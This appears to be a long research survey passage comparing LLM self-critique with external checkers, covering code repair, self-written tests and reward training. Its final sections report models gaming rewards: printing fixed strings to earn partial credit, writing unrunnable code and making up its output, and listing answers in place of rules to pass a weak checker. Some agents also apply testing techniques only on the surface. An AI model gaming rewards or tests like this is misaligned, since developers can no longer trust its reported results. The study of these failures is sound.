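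*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* also argues that studies overstated the benefit of self-critique by comparing it with baselines that used fewer model responses. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise each other's answers. On GSM8K, two rounds of debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 used nine responses and scored 83.0%, while a majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

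A weak first prompt can also make self-critique look more effective than it is. An earlier paper reported that self-critique raised scores from 44% to 67% on a task that asks for text meeting a set of constraints, but its critique prompt described the requirements more fully than its first prompt did. When the first prompt included the full requirements, the first answer scored 81.8%, and self-critique lowered this to 75.1%.

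### Code repair against fresh samples

Programming offers a fairer test of feedback, because a test suite can check both a repaired program and a new one. In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing programs with generating new ones, using equal amounts of compute. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the smaller open model Code Llama on the short Python tasks of HumanEval and 300 harder problems from APPS.

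The repair system sampled some initial programs and ran the tests. For each failed program, the model received the error message, explained what had gone wrong and wrote a new version. The baseline used the whole budget to sample new programs and ran the same tests on them. Each system counted as successful if any of its programs passed.

Starting from a varied set of programs helped more than repeatedly repairing a few, probably because one of them was more likely to be close to correct. With GPT-4 on APPS, ten initial programs with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as 20 fresh programs, while two initial programs with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well as 22 fresh ones. In the most favourable settings, the advantage of repair over fresh programs reached 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval. It was larger on hard problems, up to 34% for GPT-3.5 on competition-level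 ones. Counting tokens instead of programs produced the same overall pattern.

Poor explanations of what was wrong with a program limited models' ability to repair it. When Olausson and colleagues replaced a weaker model's explanations with those of a stronger model, repairing programs beat sampling new ones at every budget. In a small study with human programmers, the share of GPT-4's repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with its own explanations to 52.6% with human ones. The programmers were better at finding out why a program was wrong, though no better than the tests at deciding whether it was.

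The same tests selected and graded the programs, as in the SWE-bench experiment by Brown and colleagues, so some of the passing programs may be wrong. If the test suite is weak, repair could produce wrong programs that pass more often than fresh sampling does, because the repairing model sees an input on which its program failed.

### The verdict, the error message and the extra attempts

A model in a loop with an external checker has three advantages over a model that answers once: it gets more attempts, a reliable verdict for choosing which attempt to keep, and error messages that may improve the next attempt. The experiments can be used to estimate how much each one helps.

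Extra attempts alone barely helped on the puzzle and planning sets, where majority voting over 15 answers changed GPT-4's score by at most two points. Voting works better when the right answer is also the most common, as on GSM8K, but GPT-4 solved only 5% of the Game of 24 puzzles on the first attempt, so right answers were usually outvoted.

With the same number of attempts, adding a verdict raised the scores by between 5 and 26 points. The experiment with labels also isolates the effect of the verdict, since GPT-3.5 revised its answers both with and without labels to signal when to stop. On GSM8K it scored almost ten points higher with the labels. A verdict raises scores in this way only if the model can make further attempts, because it can show that an answer is wrong but can't supply a better one.

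The value of the error message varied most. When the checker named the first error instead of returning only "wrong", the score changed by two points or less in three sets but rose from 60% to 87% in Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues write that the level of feedback made very little difference, which fairly describes the other three sets but not Blocksworld. Valmeekam and colleagues had also found a rise in Blocksworld, from 74% to 86%, but they tried only 50 problems in each condition, too few to exclude chance.

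The contrast with Mystery Blocksworld suggests that error messages sometimes fail because the model lacks the skill to act on them. VAL reports the same kind of error in both versions, an action whose conditions do not hold, but GPT-4 could use that report when it concerned blocks and a table and not when the names were unfamiliar. Similarly, in code repair, human explanations helped where GPT-4's own interpretation of the error often didn't.

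*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises allowing another attempt when an external observation has changed the evidence, not merely because the last attempt failed. That is good advice for revision but too strict for fresh sampling, because GPT-4 received no new information between attempts in the ablation and still gained most of the benefit. The same work makes the useful point that a critique from a second model call is not external evidence just because the call was separate.

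### Whether the results hold for newer models

*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey by Cai, Wang and colleagues, makes five comparisons of self-critique with external checking, and external checking does better in all five. The comparisons all reuse results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so recent summaries like this one can make the evidence look newer than it is.

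The survey's "external" column also mixes sound checkers, correct labels and human advice. Its code-repair comparison compares GPT-4's explanations with human ones, but tests had already checked the programs in both cases, so neither is strictly self-critique. Cai and colleagues do report the Blocksworld exception and conclude that a model's own checks can share its blind spots, without claiming that such checks always fail.

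In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of problems, ranging from Sudoku and mathematics to factual knowledge. Each model both solved problems and judged answers, which could be its own, those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families.

One study measured "verifier gain", the share of accepted answers that are right minus the share of all answers that are right. A sound checker accepts only right answers, so its gain is always the maximum, 100% minus the solver's accuracy. To test the measure, the study took 144 pairs of solver and judge and resampled answers up to ten times until the judge accepted one. The measured improvement followed the predicted gain more closely as the number of attempts grew.

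Models gained least from judging themselves, slightly more from a judge in their own family, and most from a judge in another family. Better solvers were no better at improving their own answers and accepted more of their own wrong ones. The extra training that improved the Qwen models' reasoning also made them more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Judges from other families helped less when their solutions were more similar to the solver's.

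Lu and colleagues suggest a second reason for the small gains. Newer reasoning models may already check their work while they solve a problem, which leaves fewer errors for a separate round of checking to catch. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% from DeepSeek models, against 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that a useful check took place, but their frequency is consistent with the explanation. Checking during problem-solving may also explain a conflict with *Mind the Gap*, which found that the benefit of self-verification grew with the computation spent on training. *Mind the Gap* studied older model families, which do show some gain.

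In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) report much better results for self-critique. They asked five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, to revise their answers without outside information. Every model improved on SAT problems, which require finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Mistral Large rose from 35% to 65%, Claude Haiku 4.5 from 76% to 94%, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview from 97% to 100%.

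The gains were smaller and less consistent elsewhere. On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, two of the five models got slightly worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected 20% of its wrong answers there but changed 38% of its right ones to wrong ones, whereas on SAT it corrected 74% and made no right answers wrong. In the word game Codenames, where no clue is simply correct, the model changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

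Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easily an answer to each BBEH task can be checked. Tasks with higher ratings gained more from revision (a rank correlation of 0.65). Similarly, Lu and colleagues found that judges helped most with Sudoku, logic and mathematics, and least with factual questions, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it. Self-critique therefore works best on tasks for which an external checker is easiest to write. For example, a few lines of code can check a SAT answer exactly, so they would have caught all of the 6% of Claude Haiku's SAT answers that were still wrong after revision.

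Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with an equal number of fresh answers, a control that had removed much of the earlier gains. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the additional computation. The drop in spoiled answers on SAT is harder to explain that way and suggests that the models checked the formula.

### LLM-Modulo and the reply from reasoning models

Kambhampati and his co-authors conclude from their experiments that language models should propose answers and external checkers should decide which to accept. They call this design LLM-Modulo. Stechly and colleagues describe the ideal checker as a sound program such as VAL. Real tasks seldom have one, so they expect several partial critics to take its place, each checking an answer against the criteria available to it. The system accepts an answer when all the critics agree.

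A checker that requires several critics to agree is sound only if each critic is sound and their criteria together cover everything the person wanted. For example, if one critic checks that a travel plan fits the budget and another checks that the connections are possible, a plan can satisfy both and still end in the wrong city.

The proposal also rests on the claim by Kambhampati's group that language models work by something like approximate retrieval, recalling patterns similar to those in their training data. On this view, checking a solution is not necessarily easier for a model than producing one, even when checking takes less computation, and better prompting is unlikely to make the model's checks reliable.

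Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) challenge this view of self-correction in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They let a model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, had a second model plant an error, and then let the first model continue as though it had written the error itself. In one case the altered text used an overtime rate of 1.5 where the problem gave 1.2. Without being asked to check, Llama 3.3 calculated the wrong pay, wrote that the problem gave 1.2, and corrected the figure.

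On GSM8K, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 96.4% without a planted error and 89.3% with one. On a harder set of competition problems, it fell from 91.9% to 90.0%. Other models recovered less often. On GSM8K, QwQ, another reasoning model, fell from 95.2% to 66.4%, Llama 3.3 from 96.4% to 43.1%, and the small Command R7B from 88.0% to 10.8%. When QwQ had to continue from an opening that a different model had written, it scored only 24.0%, so its checking depended partly on a familiar style of text.

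The planted errors were probably easier to notice than natural ones, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge. Many contradicted the problem statement, which the model could still read. A model that misreads the problem has no such contradiction to find, because its reasoning agrees with its misreading. Even so, the result is evidence against the claim that models cannot usefully check their own reasoning. So are the SAT results and GPT-4's improvement in the Game of 24 when it reasoned before judging.

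The rule that external checkers should decide does not depend on that claim. A reasoning model that corrects most of its errors produces better proposals, and a sound checker can still catch the errors that remain. How much the checker adds for such a model is less clear. Lu, Stav, Silver and their colleagues compared models with and without self-checking, but none of them included an external checker as a separate condition. To measure its benefit directly, researchers could repeat the ablation by Stechly and colleagues with a current reasoning model on problems hard enough to leave room for improvement.

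## Experiments in which the model writes its own tests

Coding systems often run a program in a real interpreter but use expected outputs written by the model. If the model misreads the task, it can then make the same mistake in both the program and the test. In the median example, the function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4] and the test expects 3.

### Choosing programs by agreement

CodeT (2022), an early method, samples many programs and many tests, runs every program on every test, and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. In its basic form, a group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass, and CodeT returns a program from the highest-scoring group. A wrong program that few others match ends up in a small group, and a single wrong test adds little to any group's score.

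Suppose a model writes 90 median functions, of which 60 return the upper of the two middle values and 30 average them. It also writes ten tests. Six use lists of odd length, three expect the upper value for a list of even length, and one expects the average. The 60 programs that return the upper value pass nine tests and score 60 × 9 = 540. The other 30 pass seven and score 30 × 7 = 210. CodeT therefore chooses a program that returns the upper value, which is wrong if the person wanted the average. It would have chosen correctly if most of the programs and tests had used the average. CodeT removes a model's occasional mistakes but keeps those it makes most of the time.

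### How often generated tests are wrong

An approach that takes less computation is for the model to write one program and one set of tests, then repair the program if a test fails. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried this with four models from 2024 in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*. Each model wrote a program and ten tests from the problem description, then had up to two rounds of repair. In a second condition, the models used the benchmark's own tests instead. The table gives results on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with about 80 times as many tests. For these results, the models saw the input, expected output and actual output of a failed test.

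| Model | First program | Repaired with benchmark tests | Repaired with own tests | Own test suites with no wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 92.1% | 85.4% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0% | 94.5% | 79.3% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8% | 81.7% | 67.1% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 81.7% | 84.1% | 75.6% | 44.5% |

Every model improved with the benchmark's tests and got worse with tests the models wrote themselves. About 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were correct, but one error in a suite of ten tests is enough to reject a correct program. Chen and colleagues found that 59% of the ten-test suites had no errors, whereas about 34% would have had none if the errors fell at random. The errors therefore cluster on certain problems, as they would if the model had misread those problems.

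As with self-critique, revising a program in response to self-written tests is risky when most first attempts are already right. GPT-4o's first program was usually right, but its test suite contained an error on 41% of problems. On HumanEval and MBPP, programs that failed a generated test were more often right than wrong. A wrong expected output also gives the model a wrong target, and more detailed feedback did more harm. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 2.4 points when it learned only that its program had failed, and by 9.7 points when it also saw the failed test.

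On LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems, the models' first programs are wrong more often, so a failed test is more likely to mean a real bug. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method has potential there, but only GPT-4o improved overall. With pass-or-fail feedback, its score rose from 46.0% to 49.1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score did not change and the other two models' scores fell.

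They also tried removing the expected outputs. The model saw a trace of the program's variables as the program ran on a test input, but wasn't told whether the result was right. After two rounds, all four models had improved on LiveCodeBench, though only by 0.5 to 1.6 points, and some scores still fell on the easier problems. The trace records only what the program did, so a wrong expected output can't mislead the model, but the model still has to decide what the program should have done.

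### Estimating whether a reference program is reliable

Another way to get expected outputs is to compute them with a second program. A slow program that tries every possibility is often easier to write correctly than a fast one, so a model can write the slow one as the reference for differential testing. This reference may also be wrong, so *ExeCRE* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates its reliability before using it to check other programs.

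The model writes ten slow programs for a problem and extracts the input format and limits from the problem statement. Ordinary software uses the format and limits to generate hundreds of random valid inputs, runs all ten programs on each one, and records which programs gave the most common output. The software then applies the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979 that estimates the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the true answers.

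The method allows for the majority being wrong. Let *m* be the estimated share of inputs on which the majority is reliable, *u* the probability that a program agrees with the majority on those inputs, and *v* the probability that it disagrees with the majority on the rest. The program's reliability score is

*mu* + (1 − *m*)*v*

Dong and colleagues describe a coupon that requires a subtotal of at least 25 and at least three items. Of seven programs, three are correct, two require a subtotal above 25, and two require more than three items. For three items totaling exactly 25, all four faulty programs reject the coupon, so the majority vote is wrong. On other inputs the two kinds of faulty program disagree, and the Dawid–Skene model uses this pattern to score the correct programs higher.

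If the best program scores at least 0.95, its outputs become the expected outputs of new tests. Otherwise, the system uses only the example tests published with the problem. On 182 LiveCodeBench problems, GPT-5.2 solved 62.7% without revision and 72.8% with ExeCRE. TextGrad, which revises programs using a model's written critiques, reached 69.9%. ConTested, in which the model writes and repairs its own tests, solved fewer problems than GPT-5.2 did without revision.

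ExeCRE also gave misleading feedback far less often. It reported a fault in an already correct program on 14 problems, compared with 105 for ConTested and 113 for TextGrad. Much of TextGrad's misleading feedback evidently did no lasting harm, since its final score was only 2.9 points lower than ExeCRE's. GPT-5.2 may have seen these problems in training. With the two older models, whose training ended before the problems appeared, ExeCRE beat TextGrad by 1.0 and 1.6 points, which is close to the variation between runs.

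The estimate depends heavily on the model that writes the programs. With DeepSeek-V3.2, ExeCRE adopted a reference program on about half the problems, and 87% of those references were correct. With the small Llama 3.1 8B, only 50% of the adopted references were correct.

Dong and colleagues tested whether ExeCRE does worse when wrong programs share a bug. It adopted a wrong reference 10.2% of the time when all the wrong programs for a problem behaved identically, and 10.0% of the time when they behaved in five or more different ways. But when the wrong programs behaved identically, there were on average only 1.9 of them among the ten, and every problem in the test had at least one correct program. The result is therefore weak evidence about what happens when most of the programs share a misreading. If all ten median functions returned the upper middle value, they would agree on every input,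 and ExeCRE could not detect the error.

### Checks fitted to labelled examples

Unlike agreement, labels can provide information about what the person wanted. *AutoPyVerifier* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2026) starts with answers that a benchmark has graded as right or wrong, and searches for a few short Python functions that reproduce the grades.

A language model first writes several sets of functions that each return true or false for an answer. At each of 20 steps, the software chooses one set to improve. It scores the sets mainly by F1, which falls with both false acceptances and false rejections. It adds a bonus for sets it has seldom tried and subtracts a penalty for sets with many functions. One model call diagnoses examples of both kinds of error, and a second writes up to three revised sets. The final sets contain one to six functions.

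GPT-4.1 supplied the answers. When GPT-5.4 wrote the checks, the search raised F1 from 38.8 to 80.1 on AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 47.4 to 79.6 on LiveCodeBench. On ComplexFuncBench, which tests multi-step calls to software functions, F1 rose from 30.1 to 85.1. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, F1 rose less, from 28.5 to 42.6.

Many of the checks were nearly useless before the search. Eight of the 20 starting scores (five models on four benchmarks) are within 0.1 point of what a checker that rejects every answer would score, assuming that F1 is averaged over right and wrong answers. Claude Haiku 4.5's checks for LiveCodeBench never rose above that level. The models could write Python that ran, but in these cases they needed the graded examples to learn which properties separated right answers from wrong ones.

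The final scores are optimistic, because Pezeshkpour and Hruschka measured them on the examples used in the search and reported the best of several settings. In a stricter test, they applied the same checks to answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4's checks still scored 74.8 on AIME and 78.7 on LiveCodeBench, but on ComplexFuncBench they did no better than before the search. This test reused the same problems, so it does not show how the checks would do on new ones.

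The instructions also barred the checks from running code, so on LiveCodeBench they inspected each program without testing it. A language model extracted the information that the functions examined, so the verdict still depended partly on a model's reading. The checks still helped when GPT-4.1 could call them as tools on a draft answer, raising its accuracy from 34.7% to 51.7% on IFBench and by 1.6 to 6.6 points on the other benchmarks.

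### Agents told to use a testing technique

Most of these experiments used short, self-contained problems and fixed procedures. In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu reported what coding agents did on a larger task when he named a technique but didn't tell them how to apply it (*How well do agents use test/verification techniques?*). The agents had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust. The task came from Luu's earlier comparison of programming languages, in which agents worked from the format's published standard and its list of corrections. They had no internet access and could not see the tests that would grade them.

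Luu tried 26 prompts. One gave no testing instructions, and the others added a short request such as "Use test-driven development", which means writing tests before the code. Several named tools that prove or exhaustively check formal properties, including Lean 4, Verus, Kani and TLA+. Others asked for fuzzing, which runs a program on random inputs, or for property-based testing, which also checks that the outputs have some stated property. Hegel, QuickCheck and Proptest are libraries for property-based testing. Luu also tried four skills, which are files of reusable instructions for agents. The agents used GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Each condition had 80 runs at each of two effort levels, for a total of about 4,800 runs. A run succeeded if its program passed every hidden test.

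Luu recorded six guesses in advance. He was 55% confident that test-driven development would do worse than average, 52% confident that formal methods would not do better, and 95% confident that "Make no mistakes" would not beat a prompt with no instructions. He also expected none of the three published skills to help, with 65% confidence for the ECC and Hegel skills and 55% for the one from the security firm Trail of Bits. He counts all six guesses as correct, treating the slightly higher score of "Make no mistakes" as chance. He had also expected Lean to do well among the formal tools and a skill he wrote himself to do badly, but he had not recorded these expectations, and both were wrong.

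| Result | Conditions, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| Average or below | Verus, Alloy, differential testing, Hegel with its skill, Lean 4, QuickCheck, test-driven development, Spin, Hegel, Trail of Bits skill, rstest, Rust's built-in tests, Creusot, mutation testing, agent's choice of technique, fuzzing, Insta, SMT solvers |
| Above average, but below no instructions | TLA+, metamorphic testing, ECC skill |
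| No instructions | The default prompt |
| Above no instructions | Audit, audit and fuzz risky areas, "Make no mistakes", Kani, ACL2, Proptest, property-based testing, Luu's own skill |

Luu warns against reading much into the order of the conditions. No condition was far ahead of the rest, and "Make no mistakes" came three places above the default prompt even though the agents behaved the same way under both. If half the runs in a condition succeed, the standard error for 160 runs is about 4 percentage points. A few runs can also change a condition's position. Of the agents given the ECC skill, seven never opened it and nine opened it late, and all 16 of those runs passed every test. Luu places the skill eight positions lower when counting only the runs it influenced. Effort also mattered, with auditing giving the best results at the higher effort level but below-average results at the lower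 one.

The agents' behaviour is more informative than the ranking. They mostly wrote the tests they would have written anyway and used the named technique superficially. With Verus, they proved simple facts about array bounds, or statements whose conclusion repeated the assumption, but did not verify the Zstd code itself. With TLA+, 159 of 160 agents built a model of the format, but Luu found no case where an error in the model led to a change in the Rust program. Kani caught one non-trivial bug in 160 runs.

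Writing more tests did not help either. Agents given the test-driven prompt wrote about twice as many tests as usual, and 67 of 160 had a failing test before they wrote any substantial code, compared with none under the default prompt. Their programs were worse than average.

Many tests could not detect the bugs they were meant to find. Zstd programs have to write and read certain streams of bits in opposite orders, and agents often got this wrong. They tested it with palindromic data, which reads the same in both directions. Another feature uses four streams, and agents tested it with four identical ones, so a program that mixed them up would still pass.

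Differential testing came third from last, though in principle it should have caught such errors. Of 160 agents, 135 did something that could be called differential testing, but none wrote two full implementations to compare. Where a comparison might have exposed a bug, they wrote the same code twice and repeated the bug. Of the 152 agents that audited their code, 151 claimed to find a problem and changed something, but they often repeated the original mistake in the audit.

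These results come from one author, one model and mainly one task. Luu also ran each condition 40 times on IMAP, a standard for reading email, and got similar results, and he tried a few other standards. He describes the work as quick and leaves out many experimental details. He excluded runs in which ACL2 ran out of memory, which may have affected its high ranking. The experiment shows what happens when someone merely names a technique, not how well the technique works when an expert uses it. Luu reports that in his own work, agents write reasonable tests once he has helped them set up a structure.

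### What has to come from outside

Crash detection needs the least outside information, because it requires no expected output. In Luu's language comparison, 36 of 40 programs written in Clojure at medium effort failed because a conversion raised an error on byte values from 128 to 255. A test containing such a byte could reveal that bug even if the model didn't know the right output. But a program that reads bits in the wrong order can return wrong data without crashing. In the Rust experiment, agents spent much of their effort checking whether malformed data caused crashes, and most of that data was rejected before it reached the difficult code.

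A written standard can settle what the output should be, but the model still has to read it correctly. Luu's agents all worked from the same standard, and many made the same mistakes in both the program and its tests. Luu's own skill, which came first, asked agents to list likely mistakes and alternative interpretations, then choose a test input that would give different results under each. This is the right kind of test, but agents that identified a risk did not always write one. One agent identified the order of the bits as risky, derived it again, audited the code, and then tested it with a palindrome, which is the same in either order and so could not reveal a reversal.

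An agent could have found the reversed bits by comparing results with a trusted reference program, such as an existing Zstd program, on data that was not a palindrome. A second program from the same model is a weaker substitute, because it may contain the same bug.

Labelled examples can expose a mistake that the program and its tests share, but only if they include an input for which the mistake changes the output, such as a list of even length for the median function.

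## Training experiments that use compiler and test results as reward

The experiments described so far used a checker to select or correct answers and left the model unchanged. Developers also use compilers and tests to train models, by rewarding programs that pass. A false acceptance does more damage during training, because it makes the model more likely to write similar wrong programs.

### How one training step works

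The usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program computes the reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a common version called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For code, one step goes as follows:

1. The model writes several programs for the same task, for example eight.
2. A test harness runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage.
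3. The harness gives a program a reward of 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 otherwise.
4. The training software compares each reward with those of the rest of the group.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better-scoring programs more likely and the others less likely.

The comparison in step 4 produces a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

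If two of the eight programs pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each passing program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about +1.73, and each failing program gets about −0.58.

If the tests also accept one wrong program, the mean reward rises to 0.375 and the standard deviation to 0.48, so the three accepted programs get +1.29 each and the other five get −0.77 each. The wrong program goes from −0.58 to +1.29, so the update reinforces it as strongly as the two correct ones.

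| Verdicts on a group of eight with two right programs | Accepted programs | Rejected programs |
|---|---|---|
| Both right programs accepted | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Both right programs and one wrong one accepted | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| One right program accepted, the other rejected | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Both right programs rejected | none | 0 |

If all eight programs get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Like repeated sampling, training therefore doesn't help with a task if the model never writes a correct program for it. Rad and colleagues conclude that this kind of training can strengthen approaches the model already has but can't reliably add new ones.

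### From CodeRL to DeepSeek-R1

CodeRL, which Salesforce researchers published in 2022, used test results as a training reward and added a second network, the critic, to estimate which parts of a program had contributed to the result. RLEF, from Meta in 2024, gave the model several attempts at each program during training. The model read the output of failed tests and revised its program, and the reward depended on whether the final version passed. DeepSeek-R1 applied GRPO to mathematics and code on a large scale in 2025. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) credit DeepSeek-R1 with popularising verifiable rewards, which most open reasoning models now use.

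### Partial credit for compiling and running

On a hard task, every program the model writes may fail the tests, so some developers give partial credit to programs that at least compile or run. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that adding a compiler signal to the reward helped a model translate Java into Python. The scheme in *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a Python program 0.2 if its syntax is valid, 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests it passes.

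Partial credit can have more influence than its size suggests. If four programs in a group get 0.2 and four get 0, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.1, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The advantages would be the same if the first four programs had passed every test. On a task the model can't yet solve, the update therefore reinforces programs that earn partial credit as strongly as it would reinforce correct ones.

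*Agnostics* (2025) reports an experiment with partial credit in which a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open Qwen family learned to program in Lua. Programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer earned a reward of 0.2. The model's total from these partial rewards grew faster than its total from full rewards, and many of its programs ignored the problem and printed a fixed string. The resulting models scored lower than one from the main experiments, which gave no partial credit. A program that prints a fixed string would also earn 0.6 under the *SecureCodeRL* scheme.

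Rewarding only a full pass also has a drawback, because the reward doesn't reflect anything the tests don't measure. In *RLPF* (2026), a model trained on correctness alone wrote correct programs, but 36.6% of them ran no faster than the baseline. Adding speed to the reward cut that share to 15.0%. Each figure comes from one training run.

### Random errors in the reward

Tests are sometimes wrong, and the simplest assumption is that they err at random. Let *r* be the false rejection rate, alongside the false acceptance rate *f* used earlier, and let *correct* be 1 for a right program and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then

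*f* + (1 − *f* − *r*) × *correct*

If the tests pass 20% of wrong programs (*f* = 0.2) and fail 10% of right ones (*r* = 0.1), a wrong program earns 0.2 on average and a right one earns 0.9. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant *f* and leaves the difference of 0.7, which Rad and colleagues call *J*. When *J* is positive, the training signal is weaker than with perfect tests but still favours right programs. When *J* is zero, the signal does not distinguish right programs from wrong ones, and when *J* is negative, it favours wrong programs.

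Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly changing some of the verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt. The table gives averages over five runs.

| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
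| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever *J* was positive and collapsed when it was slightly negative. Rad and colleagues summarise the theory as "rate, not fate": random errors slow learning but don't change the final accuracy. The experiment is better evidence for the slowing than for the unchanged final accuracy, because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the scores were still far apart. In the theory, final accuracy does depend on *J* if the developer penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, a common way to stabilise training, so errors then lower it permanently. Gupta and Joshi cite a study with such a penalty in which random errors lowered performance by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending on the model.

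At *J* = 0.3, false acceptances did more harm than false rejections. Rad and colleagues link this to their formulas for late training, but under those formulas, false rejections should do more harm. Conditions at the start of training explain the result better. In a large group, the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong programs is *J* divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. When the model is right 12.8% of the time, rejecting 70% of right programs means that few programs are rewarded, and the gap is about 1.6. Accepting 70% of wrong programs spreads rewards across both right and wrong programs, and the gap is about 0.7.

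The damage also depends on how the errors are distributed within a group. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on the short Python tasks of MBPP. In some runs, they reversed the test results for a whole group at once. With 20% of groups reversed, the share of tests passed stayed within one point of the 89.0% reached with correct results, and with 30% it was two points lower. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, since the validation set had only 90 problems and the interval at 20% allows a loss of 2.9 points.

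Reversing individual programs' results was more harmful. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the model's best score from 90.0% to 86.4%. This is probably because it can create nonzero advantages in groups whose programs are all right or all wrong. If all eight programs are right, reversing every result leaves the rewards equal, so every advantage is zero, but reversing just one gives that correct program an advantage of −2.65.

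Plesner and colleagues also replaced the test run with a model judge, which read the program and the tests and predicted which tests would pass. The specification stayed the same, so the experiment directly compares running the tests with judging by reading.

| Source of the reward | Best share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| No training | 48.7% |
| Running the tests | 90.0% |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 87.1% |
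| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 70.4% |

Training with the larger judge came within three points of training with the real tests. The smaller judge fell almost 20 points short but still produced a large improvement. Each judge was used in only one run, so the three-point gap may be chance, but the smaller judge's gap is less likely to be.

Some models tolerate random reward errors better than others. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with the rewards reversed on only 30%.

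Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the claim that models learn almost as well from entirely wrong answer keys. They found that keys described as 100% wrong contained correct answers. Gupta and Joshi put the share of correct answers at 16.4%, mostly because the original key was incomplete or the comparison program had failed to recognise an equivalent answer. After Zhu and Kang removed the correct answers, models trained on wrong keys did 8–10% worse on mathematics than models trained on right ones. Real human errors in a set of database-query tasks lowered performance by 5–12%. A wrong key also differs from random errors in the reward, because it rewards the same wrong answer every time.

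If a checker's error rates are known, the training software can adjust for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such corrections, and Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers. One of the corrections failed on Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, even with the true error rates.

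### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A weak test suite that gives the wrong result for a program will give the same wrong result each time it runs on that program. If a recognisable feature of an answer causes the error, training can teach the model to produce that feature.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted mistakes in an exact checker for decimal arithmetic. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, with the faulty checker and tracked their true accuracy with the original one. When the faulty checker rejected right answers in one common format, the models stopped using that format and ended with about the same accuracy as when trained with the original checker. When it accepted answers that were merely close, the models learned to give close answers. Within about 50 steps the checker accepted nearly every wrong answer, so all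 rewards in a group were equal and learning stopped.

Some planted keywords lowered final accuracy more than others. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the model opened its answers with that word and then did mostly correct arithmetic. When the keyword was "python", the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python", compared with 85.6% with the correct checker.

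Collapse was possible even when the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers, because it accepted more of them as the model learned the trigger. The outcome depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much extra reward it brought. A trigger that worked only half the time brought too little extra reward for the model to learn to use it.

A checker that runs correctly can still accept answers that don't solve the task, even when nobody planted the flaw. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which models must find a general rule for sorting examples into classes. The checker tested only whether the examples ended up in the right classes, so trained models listed each example's class instead of stating a rule. One model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks. When a stricter checker also tested the answer on renamed versions of the problem, the measured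 reward did not diverge from the true reward.

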